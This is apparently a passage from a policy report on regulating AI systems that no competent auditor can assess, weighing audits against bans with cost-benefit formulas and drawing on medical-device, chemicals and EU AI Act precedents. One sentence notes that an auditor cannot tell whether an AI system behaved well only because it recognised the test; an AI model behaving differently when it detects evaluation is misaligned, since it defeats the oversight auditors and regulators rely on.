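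The law could require auditors to show their competence before it accepts their verdicts. A firm that wanted to clear hiring software would first have to pass a blind test by finding faults planted in similar software. If no firm had passed such a test for a given kind of system, the authority would treat that kind as unassessed, however confident the firms were. The developer would then have to prove that its system is acceptable, and only a firm that had passed the test could judge the proof.

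Hardly any auditor has a measured error rate today, so a strict ban on systems whose auditors lack one would stop ordinary hiring tools along with frontier models. For hiring tools it would be better to phase in the requirement, since accreditors could build tests of auditors' accuracy fairly quickly and a court can compensate an applicant who was wrongly rejected. Even with those tests in place, an auditor could miss a kind of fault they did not cover.

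### The systems for which the argument holds

For most high-risk systems, the argument supports a better audit rather than a ban. If the provider's auditor cannot find out whether the CV ranker discriminates, the provider should hire someone who can. The provider of a biometric system that no accredited body can examine should wait a limited time for the authority to find an examiner. The disputed call router needs a court's ruling on the law.

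A ban is justified when no public or private examiner can judge whether a system's safeguards are adequate, and tests have shown that the system could do grave, irreversible harm. A few frontier models currently meet both conditions, chiefly those that can carry out serious cyberattacks or give real help with biological weapons. The law should prohibit the general release of these models until their developers have produced evidence of a kind specified in advance.

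A prohibition on a system that its auditor cannot assess should still allow some use. If nobody may run the system, nobody can learn to assess it, and the reason for the prohibition will remain. Researchers and testers need access under tight security, and a few closely supervised customers might also have it if the developer can cut them off at once.

The case for prohibiting release is strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model its auditor cannot assess. Weights are the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers. A developer can switch off a model it hosts the same day it discovers a danger, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

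## When is a ban better than relying on a weak audit?

An auditor would usually catch some dangerous systems and miss others, as the AI agents in *AuditBench* did with planted faults. Whether a regulator should rely on such an audit or ban the systems depends heavily on how much harm a missed system can do.

### The break-even catch rate

Suppose a regulator is dealing with a class of systems that look alike until somebody audits them. Five numbers describe the choice:

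- *p* is the share of systems that are dangerous.
- *s* is the share of dangerous systems that the audit catches.
- *f* is the share of acceptable systems that the audit wrongly fails.
- *B* is the benefit of deploying an acceptable system.
- *H* is the net harm of deploying a dangerous one.

A ban yields 0, because it prevents both the benefit and the harm. If the regulator allows every system that passes the audit, the average value per system is:

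(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *s*)*H*

This is the benefit from acceptable systems that pass, minus the harm from dangerous systems that the audit misses. The audit therefore beats a ban only if:

*s* > 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* / (*pH*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, that an audit wrongly fails 10% of the acceptable ones, and that each acceptable system it passes brings a benefit of 4. The audit passes 855 of the 950 acceptable systems, for a total benefit of 3,420. If each dangerous system that passes does harm of 100, the audit is better than a ban only if it misses at most 34 of them, so it must catch at least 16 of the 50, or about 32%. If each does harm of 1,000, the audit can miss only three and must catch more than about 93%.

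The same numbers show when an audit is better than having no audit and deploying everything.

| Harm of a dangerous system | Catch rate needed to beat a ban | Catch rate needed to beat deploying everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 76% |
| 100 | 32% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 0.08% |

At a harm of 10, even an audit that catches nothing is better than a ban. But an audit that catches half the dangerous systems is worse than no audit, because the losses from its false alarms exceed the harm it prevents. At a harm of 10,000, almost any audit is better than none, but only a nearly perfect one is better than a ban.

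A weak audit may be better than nothing, but that doesn't justify relying on it when a ban would be better still. At a harm of 100, deploying every system yields −1.2 per system. An auditor who passes 90% of systems at random improves this to −1.08, only because fewer systems are deployed. A ban yields 0, which is better than either.

The competence an auditor needs therefore depends on the stakes. With these numbers, an audit that catches 58% of dangerous systems, the best average rate in *AuditBench*, would be good enough if the harm were 100 but far too weak if it were 1,000. A regulator could sensibly accept an auditor for CV rankers and reject an equally accurate one for models that can attack hospitals.

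*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses similar reasoning to calculate how many tests a regulator should demand. Suppose the regulator initially thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and considers releasing an unsafe one 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe model does harm at a rate of one in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure. At one in 1,000 it needs 9,204, and at one in 10,000, 92,097. According to the paper, 915 tests are comfortably within reach of existing practice, but 92,097 are not.

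### Numbers that nobody has

The result is sensitive to *p*, the share of systems that are dangerous, and regulators seldom have a reliable figure for it. At a harm of 100, any audit beats a ban if 1% of systems are dangerous, but if 10% are, an audit must catch about 68% of the dangerous systems to beat a ban. Two regulators who disagree only about *p* could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

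Accreditors could estimate *s* by giving auditors systems with planted faults, but the greater the potential harm, the longer the test must be. At a harm of 1,000, the audit must miss no more than 6.8% of dangerous systems. To show this with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to find 43 planted faults in a row. At a harm of 10,000, it would have to find 437.

The law doesn't supply a value for *H* either. The AI Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system to an acceptable level. Teichmann concludes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that a system should not be deployed if even state-of-the-art measures cannot achieve this. But he notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias and invasion of privacy. Levy and Perl found no major European, American or Chinese framework that defines acceptable risk in numbers.

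The formula gives strange results when the possible harm has no limit. As *H* grows, the required catch rate approaches 100%, so no imperfect audit can be better than a ban. The formula would then ban even a program that plans lunch menus if someone assigned it a tiny chance of ending the world. This is another reason to require a positive sign of danger before imposing a long ban.

Because the formula uses averages, it also treats one disaster that kills 1,000 people the same as 1,000 separate accidents that kill one person each. A government might reasonably consider the disaster worse, because a society may not recover from it and has no chance to learn after the first few deaths. The government could then give the disaster a larger *H*.

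### How developers respond

The formula treats the share of dangerous systems as fixed, but an audit can change it. Developers may repair faults before the auditor arrives, just as the plants in Gujarat reduced their emissions once auditors reported honestly. In that case, a weak audit can be more valuable than its catch rate suggests. But developers may instead learn what the auditor looks for and fix only that, which lowers the catch rate without making the systems safer. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against this gaming.

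A weak rule can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a case where one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist turns it into a product, such as a CV ranker. Either can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

In a small example based on their equations, the rule makes the product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two firms share equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1. Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 0.8. The model company can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.8 anyway. The company's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.80, while the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8.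 The specialist's profit drops from 0.75 to 0.16, but it would earn nothing if it left the market.

In this example, the regulator can restore the original level of safety by also requiring the model company to add at least 0.5. In the full model, where the two firms bargain over how to share the revenue, suitable standards for both can make the product safer than it would be without regulation and leave both firms better off. This is another reason to audit the underlying model as well as the ranker built on it.

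The regulator in that model sets a low standard but enforces it perfectly, so the result does not directly apply to inaccurate audits. An auditor who reliably stops only the worst products would probably have a similar effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also assumes perfect enforcement, and it assumes that a regulator can make audits work by imposing large enough fines. However, fines do not give an auditor the skill to classify systems correctly.

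### When a pass makes people careless

The formula also assumes that a dangerous system does the same harm with or without a certificate. But a pass may make people less careful. Recruiters who would have checked an unaudited ranker's rejections might trust an audited ranker's without checking.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, discusses "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. This can happen without the auditor breaking any rules. According to the study, a badly designed standard can contribute, because an audit may appear to comply with it without achieving its creators' goals. The study also cites research on hiring audits in New York, which may meet the city's requirements but assess bias incompletely.

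A similar problem can affect "safety cases", in which a developer presents evidence and arguments that a system is safe enough to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe consequences.

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if it gives users false assurance. Suppose a missed dangerous system does harm of 100 without a certificate but 200 with one, because users stop checking its output. The doubling is only a guess, but it means the audit must catch about 66% of dangerous systems to beat a ban, instead of 32%. An audit that catches 32% now yields about −3.4 per system, much worse than the −1.2 from deploying everything without an audit.

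An auditor can reduce this harm by stating prominently what the audit did not cover. But customers may see only a logo on the provider's website, so a regulator should be careful about letting providers advertise the result of a weak audit.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

The formula describes a single decision, but regulators can also remove a product from the market or make its seller pay for the harm. Suppose a regulator can withdraw a dangerous system after it has done a tenth of the harm it would otherwise do. A harm of 1,000 then becomes 100, and the catch rate an audit needs to beat a ban falls from 93% to 32%. A weak audit is therefore easier to justify when the regulator can withdraw the product quickly.

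*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how these tools work together. A firm can pay to test a product that may be good or bad for society, and evidence continues to arrive after the product goes on sale. The ideal policy is to abandon the product if early results are bad enough, approve it if they are good enough, and withdraw it if later evidence becomes unfavorable. The firm earns the same from good and bad products, so without regulation it would sell the product immediately without testing it and never withdraw it.

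The best tools depend on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm captures all of it, a regulator can get ideal behaviour by making the firm pay for all the harm a bad product does. If much of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine, full liability discourages firms from testing promising products. For such products, Henry and colleagues recommend approval and withdrawal rules without liability, with standards more lenient than ideal so that firms have enough reason to test. When the outside benefit is smaller, they recommend keeping the ideal standards and adding some liability to discourage excessive testing.

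The recommendation to be lenient depends on assumptions that do not hold for weak AI audits. In the model, everyone sees the test results and knows how informative they are, and the regulator wants what is best for society. An auditor who cannot tell whether an AI system behaved well because it recognised the test does not know how informative the result is. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that approval requires expertise that is hard to develop in fast-moving industries, and suggest that lawsuits by victims may require less information from regulators.

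Liability could partly make up for a weak audit, because a court can examine harm that has already happened, while an auditor has to predict it. But it works poorly for disasters. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that developers do not bear damages beyond the limit of their liability. A start-up worth €10 million would lose about the same amount whether it caused €10 million or €10 billion of damage. Optimistic developers also underestimate what they will have to pay, so even unlimited liability may not deter them enough.

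### Waiting to learn more

A ban can also be temporary. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may cause a disaster. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none will happen and extends the technology to more sectors. Starting with the least dangerous sectors limits how many sectors are stuck with the technology if a disaster occurs.

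In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. By their equation, 20 years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8%. On the best adoption path, the technology reaches every sector in about 40 years if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and in almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower when the technology adds more to growth, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and because a short delay matters less when the future gains are large.

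These periods depend more on assumptions than on evidence about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage in each sector exceeds what the technology produces there, and that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how much it uses the technology. If the damage is small compared with the output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Their model also supports a temporary ban in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm. A well-chosen ban does better than no regulation because firms, which bear only part of the damage, would otherwise adopt the technology too early. The regulator has to know which uses could do the most harm but does not have to audit each system accurately, so a ban is attractive when auditors are weak. However, it would also keep good products out of those sectors.

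Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. In his model, society discovers harm only by using AI, and wider use reveals it sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4 in each. Suppose also that the later period counts for 90% as much as the earlier one. His equations then justify immediate full adoption in the following cases.

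| Situation | Highest chance of harm at which full adoption is best |
|---|---|
| Society learns nothing from use | 25% |
| Society learns from use and can stop | 39% |
| Society learns from use but cannot stop | 15% |

Learning from use therefore favours faster adoption only if society can act on what it learns. If the chance of harm is 30%, a regulator should allow a system it can later withdraw but not one it can't. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly find that, in their model, the best rule for irreversible releases is to permit those whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest.

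Both approaches to learning require somebody to notice the harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) observes that when harms are rare and extreme, people grow more optimistic that a technology is safe the longer it goes without a disaster. That confidence is reasonable only if enough time has passed for a disaster to become apparent. When harms are less visible, even a long period without reported problems may be weak evidence that a system is safe. A discriminatory CV ranker could run for years without a complaint, because the applicants it rejects don't know how it scored anyone else.

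## What rules apply when no competent examiner is available?

Regulators of medical devices and chemicals have long faced products that nobody can yet judge. Some laws keep such a product off the market until its maker supplies evidence, while others allow its sale, with or without restrictions.

### A new kind of medical device starts in the strictest class

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I includes simple products such as bandages, and class III includes devices such as implanted pacemakers, which normally need the FDA's approval before sale. Under section 513(f) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, any kind of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 goes into class III automatically, even if nobody at the FDA has examined it or found it dangerous.

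Suppose a company invents software that diagnoses an eye disease from photographs. One way to move it out of class III is to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a lower-class device already lawfully on sale. If no such device exists, the company can file a De Novo request, a route Congress created in 1997. The company proposes a lower class and submits evidence on the device's benefits and risks. The FDA grants the request if the rules for all devices, plus any special rules for this kind, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Makers of similar devices can then claim equivalence to it. If the FDA refuses, the device stays in class III and needs full approval.

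In April 2018 the FDA used this route to allow the sale of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye damage without a doctor interpreting the images. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without. The FDA could judge the program because specialists had established which patients had the disease.

The rule depends on what counts as new. A developer could argue that its latest model is equivalent to last year's because both are sold as programming assistants. OpenAI could have made this argument about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network. An AI version of the rule would have to compare what the models can do as well as what they are for.

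### When the chemicals regulator cannot tell

The American Toxic Substances Control Act has a rule for cases where the regulator cannot reach a judgement. Under section 5, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. But if the information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the effects on health and the environment, the EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.

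The order can restrict the chemical without banning it. Suppose the chemical is a solvent for cleaning electronics, and nobody has studied what happens to workers who inhale it. The EPA might let the company make a limited amount if workers wear respirators, and require an inhalation study before it makes more. The company can get the limits relaxed by supplying evidence that they are unnecessary.

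Before 2016, the EPA could issue such an order but didn't have to, and a company could start production if the review period ended without one. Congress then required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical. If the agency misses its deadline now, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. The amendment changed what happens when the EPA's scientists can't decide in time, without giving them any new knowledge.

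This rule still needs an examiner who knows enough to choose sensible limits. A respirator protects workers from many kinds of vapour, even if nobody knows exactly what the vapour does. A similarly broad precaution against an AI model's unknown dangers is harder to find. Keeping the model's weights private would at least let the developer switch it off.

### "No data, no market"

EU chemicals law relies less on an examiner's judgement. Article 5 of the REACH regulation, titled "No data, no market", prohibits companies from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have registered it, where registration is required. Companies generally must register a substance if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year, and they must provide more data for larger quantities.

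The European Chemicals Agency first checks whether the registration is complete, but this check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data. A company that hears nothing to the contrary within three weeks may start. The agency later examines a share of the registrations in more depth and can demand missing studies.

A completeness check takes much less expertise than a safety assessment, so this rule can work when examiners are scarce. But a complete file can contain weak studies. If AI law adopted the same rule, the provider of a CV ranker could submit thousands of tests of male and female first names but none of career gaps. The file would still be useful to a competent auditor who arrived later.

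All three laws imposed lighter requirements on products already in use. The about 62,000 chemicals in the EPA's first inventory did not have to go through the review for new ones. REACH gave companies that pre-registered existing substances until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register them fully, depending mainly on the quantity. Devices sold before May 1976 did not automatically go into class III.

### The shortage of medical-device certifiers

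The EU's 2017 medical device regulation was stricter. It required new certificates for devices already on sale for years, as well as for new ones. Except for most of the lowest-risk devices, every product needed a valid certificate from a notified body to be sold.

The notified bodies also had to qualify again. *Number 8* (Brennan, 2019) reported that member states had designated just eight by 16 December 2019, about five months before the regulation was due to apply. During the pandemic the EU postponed that date to May 2021, but certificates issued under the old rules would still expire by 26 May 2024.

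By the time the European Commission proposed a further extension in January 2023, there were 36 designated bodies. The proposal gave these figures.

| Certificates and applications | Number |
|---|---|
| Old certificates due to expire between January 2023 and 26 May 2024 | 21,406 |
| Applications for new certificates by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| New certificates issued by October 2022 | 1,990 |
| New certificates that notified bodies expected to have issued by May 2024 | About 7,000 |

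Manufacturers were partly responsible, because many had not applied for certificates. But notified bodies had issued certificates for only about a quarter of the applications received. Without a change in the law, hospitals could have lost devices that nobody had found to be unsafe.

Regulation (EU) 2023/607 extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most of the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by 26 September 2024. The manufacturer also could not significantly change the device's design or purpose, and the device could not present an unacceptable risk to health or safety.

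These conditions kept manufacturers from simply waiting for the next deadline. The devices also had certificates under the old rules and had been used on patients, so there was some evidence about their safety. That evidence was limited, since PIP's breast implants had also been certified, but it was more than anyone has for an AI system that no outsider has examined.

### Why the EU postponed its AI rules

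The AI Act could also have kept products off the market because nobody was available to assess them. If a provider of biometric software can't rely on harmonised standards or common specifications, it needs a notified body. If no member state has designated one for that kind of system, the provider can't complete the assessment and so can't lawfully sell the product. Article 46 lets authorities make temporary exceptions for reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, but a shortage of assessors is not among them.

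The EU postponed the high-risk rules before this could happen. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, blame late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks. They say that keeping the original date of August 2026 would significantly increase the cost of implementation.

The European standards organisations missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were also behind schedule one week before they were due to name their national authorities in August 2025.

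| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the listed product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

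The Annex III duties therefore start 16 months late and the product duties one year late. Until the Annex III duties start, the provider of a CV ranker doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without certification, as long as the design remains unchanged. A significant change triggers the full duties, including the conformity assessment. A provider therefore has a reason to launch its ranker in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and perhaps to put off improvements that would count as significant.

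The shortage of assessors explains only part of this delay. Providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, assess themselves, so the CV ranker would not have needed a notified body. The EU could have postponed outside assessment where no assessor was available and still required providers to keep logs, document their tests and arrange human oversight. Those duties were harder to interpret without the missing standards, but providers could still have carried them out.

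### Letting existing assessors start early

The amendments also try to increase the number of assessors. An organisation that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI inside them can submit one application and go through one assessment, rather than one of each under each law. A body designated under several of the listed product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

But the single procedure is available only where the relevant product law provides for it. BSI's *BSI Group recommendations for the AI omnibus* (2026) points out that the medical-device regulation, for example, does not provide for it. BSI, a certification company, was commenting on the Commission's proposal, but the final law keeps this limit.

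Each designation will specify what the body may assess. The law uses one set of codes for regulated products, another for biometric systems and a third for types of AI technology. This should keep a body that knows only medical imaging from assessing emotion-recognition software. The codes don't measure how often a body's assessments are correct.

Existing notified bodies can also assess high-risk AI in their own sectors before they are designated under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, an authority must already have checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence under the relevant product law. The bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

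The competence check is the weak part of this arrangement. BSI notes that authorities checked whether staff at medical-device bodies could assess medical devices, not whether they could assess AI-specific risks. Most of those checks took place before the AI Act's requirements existed. An assessor may know how a heart monitor should work and still not recognise that the data used to train its software left out a group of patients.

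The early power may also end six months before the duties for AI in medical devices begin. According to a recital, it lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in late January 2028. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying and has no provision ending the power while an application is pending. If authorities follow the recital, a body still waiting for designation could have to stop just when manufacturers most need it.

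One of BSI's other objections did succeed. The Commission had proposed dropping the provisions that let notified bodies examine and test the data behind AI in regulated products, but the final law restores them. Assessors therefore have the access they need to find a gap in the training data, though they still have to know what to look for.

The shortage does not affect some products because the law does not require an outside assessor for them. AI in a regulated product is high-risk under the product-safety route only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this rule because adding AI can make a product more dangerous. Their example is custom-made medical software that informs decisions where a mistake could kill the patient, which can belong to the highest device class without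 needing an outside assessment and so is not high-risk under that route. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises assessors, but the gap follows from the wording of the AI Act and the medical device law.

### What the AI Office can add

The AI Office now also supervises the systems for which it arranges third-party assessments, such as those that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Most of these assessments will probably be of biometric systems, because companies assess their own systems in the other Annex III areas and national authorities remain responsible for most AI in regulated products.

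The AI Office cannot make up for a shortage of notified bodies, because the final law requires the Commission to entrust the assessments to those bodies. The proposal had said only that the Commission "may" do so. If no body has been designated for a particular biometric system, the AI Office has no one to assess it. BSI complained that the proposal did not explain how the Commission would choose among the bodies, and the amended article still sets no selection criteria.

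The European Commission's unit for evaluating AI has 36 people, compared with more than 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amendments call for "adequate" resources, including permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but leave the amount to the EU's budget process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

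The postponement does not cover general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to them and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. But the Act doesn't require approval before a model goes on sale, so if the AI Office cannot tell whether the safeguards of a model like GPT-6 Astra are adequate, the model stays available unless the Commission acts. The default is therefore more permissive for the models that are easiest to justify banning than for a face-recognition system.

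### How many bodies are ready?

Probably very few notified bodies have been designated under the AI Act so far, and there may be none. Some companies have received accreditation, the step before designation. In March 2026 BSI (2026) announced that it had temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council to assess biometric systems for remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by physical or behavioural traits. DEKRA, another certification company, has accreditation from the same council and describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act.

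An accredited company becomes a notified body only after a member state designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. BSI and DEKRA may therefore be close to ready for biometric systems, but two accredited companies are little evidence of capacity across all the products the Act covers.

Medical devices look more difficult. In October 2025, Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). In a later statement on the amendments, it complained that legislators had left almost two years "largely unused". Team-NB thinks designation can begin only after further EU and national acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave until August 2028 for member states to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess the products.

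The history of medical-device regulation supports Team-NB's concern. Notified bodies could apply under that regulation from November 2017. The first was designated in January 2019, about 14 months later, and only eight had been designated after 25 months. If the AI designation process began in February 2027 and took as long, the first designation would come in April 2028, leaving about four months to assess products before the duties begin. The eighth would come in March 2029.

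Designation under the AI Act may be faster, because existing bodies can reuse documents from their earlier designations. The medical-device rules also required joint inspections with experts from the Commission and other member states, which the AI Act does not itself require. But delays can continue after bodies are designated. The EU had 36 medical-device bodies in early 2023 and still could not clear the backlog.

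Team-NB thinks the extra year from the delay is too short, while BSI worries that uncertainty about dates discourages companies from investing in AI expertise. BSI therefore wanted a postponement with a fixed end date, which the final law provides. It also wanted authorities to check existing bodies only for the additional skills that AI requires, which would be faster and save BSI money. Not rechecking their independence and integrity seems reasonable, as long as authorities use the time saved to test whether the staff can assess AI.

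### The arguments over the delay

The strongest argument for postponement is that companies cannot obtain a certificate from a body that does not exist. They did not cause the delay in designating assessors, and a ban would have punished them for it. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), summarises several industry groups' positions. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, called the delay necessary and asked for fixed dates. SME United, an association for smaller businesses, said its members needed standards and official guidance first. Two telecommunications associations wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were ready.

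The telecommunications proposal would have made the starting date depend on when standards bodies finished their work, and they had already missed two deadlines. Companies help write these standards, so those that gain from a delay might have less reason to hurry. The Commission had also proposed tying the dates to the availability of standards and other tools, but with a final deadline. BSI objected that standards are voluntary and should not determine when legal duties begin. The final law has fixed dates, so late standards will not move them automatically, though legislators could vote for another delay.

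Consumer and civil-society groups objected that the delay leaves people unprotected for longer. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticised the postponement and several other changes, such as the proposal to end registration for systems that providers had decided were not high-risk. The final law keeps a simplified form of registration. In November 2026, civil-society groups were again urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

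Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that changing the timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, so it had no comparable estimate of the harm to job applicants, patients or people misidentified by face-recognition software.

Civil-society groups were right that the postponement was broader than the shortage of assessors required, but some products would otherwise have had no lawful route to the market, as industry argued. A narrower extension could have dealt with both problems. For example, the EU could have let a biometric system stay on sale if its provider had applied to an assessor, documented its tests and found no sign of serious danger. It had imposed similar conditions on medical devices in 2023.

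### What decided between a ban and permission

The severity of the possible harm does not explain these differences. A faulty pacemaker can kill its user, but the EU gave manufacturers more time to sell existing models without new certificates. An American company that invents a much less dangerous device must wait for the FDA's decision before selling it.

| Rule | Products affected | If nobody can judge the product |
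|---|---|---|
| US device law | New kinds of device | Prohibited |
| US chemicals law before 2016 | New chemicals | Permitted after the review period, unless the EPA acted |
| US chemicals law since 2016 | New chemicals | Prohibited or restricted |
| REACH | New chemicals, and existing ones after a transition | Prohibited without data, permitted with a complete file |
| EU device law since the 2023 extension | Devices with old certificates | Permitted for a limited time, with conditions |
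| AI Act before the high-risk duties begin | New and existing systems | Permitted |

Much of the difference comes from whether people already depend on the product. A ban on a new device leaves patients with the treatments they had before. When old devices were about to lose their certificates, hospitals could identify what they would lose, and governments had a strong reason to relent. AI companies could also point to products they were already selling, while the people a faulty CV ranker would reject in 2027 could not know this in advance.

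The outcome also depends on who must act to change it. American medical device law keeps an unexamined new device off the market even if the FDA does nothing. Under the old chemicals law, a product could go to market if the regulator did nothing, so understaffing made the regulator more lenient. Under the AI Act's original timetable, a shortage of assessors would have blocked some products, but legislators changed the timetable before the duties applied.

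They were responding partly to failures on their own side, because national governments and the standards organisations had missed their deadlines. A ban would therefore have been hard to defend to companies that were ready to comply. A ban on AI systems that no auditor can assess would probably be hard to defend too, if the state had never funded or accredited anyone to assess them.

Such a ban is more likely to last if it applies to new releases before customers depend on them, and if the government starts training and testing examiners well before the ban takes effect. Legislators should also set the terms of any extension in advance. The 2023 extension required device manufacturers to apply to a notified body and sign an agreement with it within 18 months. The AI Act's postponement sets no comparable conditions for providers, so a company that doesn't prepare before December 2027 has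 the same right to sell as one that has spent the time testing its product.

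## How would staged approval work?

When the EU gave device makers more time in 2023, the devices had already been in use for years. A new AI system has no record of use, and a complete ban would stop it from acquiring one. Staged approval grants permission in steps, each wider than the last and dependent on evidence from the one before.

A staged scheme needs a limit on use, a list of evidence to collect, a rule for widening and a rule for withdrawal. For the CV ranker, a regulator might set them like this:

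- Five employers may use the ranker for six months, while a recruiter still reads every application.
- The provider records how often the ranker shortlists equally qualified applicants with and without career gaps.
- If the two rates differ by less than two percentage points over 5,000 applications of each kind, the provider may sell to 100 employers.
- If they differ by more than three points, the provider must switch the ranker off and correct it.

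The numbers are illustrative. If the difference falls between two and three points, the ranker stays with its five employers while the provider collects more data, so an examiner who is unsure doesn't have to choose between banning it and allowing general sale. The examiner's job is also easier, because reading a result from real use takes less skill than predicting it. But somebody still has to think of career gaps before the trial starts, or the provider won't record them.

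### How medicines move through trial phases

An American drug company sends its laboratory and animal data to the FDA and may begin testing on people 30 days later, unless the agency objects. The trials then run in three phases, each larger than the last. The last column of the table shows how easily each phase could miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000.

| Phase | Typical size | What researchers mainly look for | Chance of seeing no case |
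|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 people | Side effects and tolerable doses | 92% with 80 people |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work | 74% with 300 patients |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Benefits compared with risks | 5% with 3,000 patients |

The FDA can stop a trial at any point by ordering a "clinical hold", which lasts until the company has dealt with the problem. Companies keep reporting side effects after approval, because some are too rare to appear even in a large trial.

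A small trial can still go badly wrong. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received an experimental antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes all six had severe immune reactions. Their organs began to fail, though they all survived. The trial's small size protected everyone else, but the researchers had dosed the last man before they could see how the first reacted. European guidance now recommends pausing after the first person is dosed. An AI trial has the same weakness if a developer adds users before harm to earlier users has had time to show up.

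### California's permits for driverless cars

California applies staged approval to an AI product, the self-driving vehicle. A company must test its vehicles on public roads with a driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial driverless service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

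These distances prove little about fatal crashes. By the same arithmetic as for other clean records, 50,000 miles without a death would show only that deaths happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. The rate on American roads is roughly one death per 80 million miles. The miles are more useful for finding frequent faults, and companies have to report collisions, hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic.

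The company must also submit a safety case to show that its cars pose no "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the rules don't define the term, so the department has wide discretion. The department may consult outside experts, but it charges $3,275 to process a deployment application. At the salaries Stein and colleagues reported, that would pay a deep-learning engineer for about a week.

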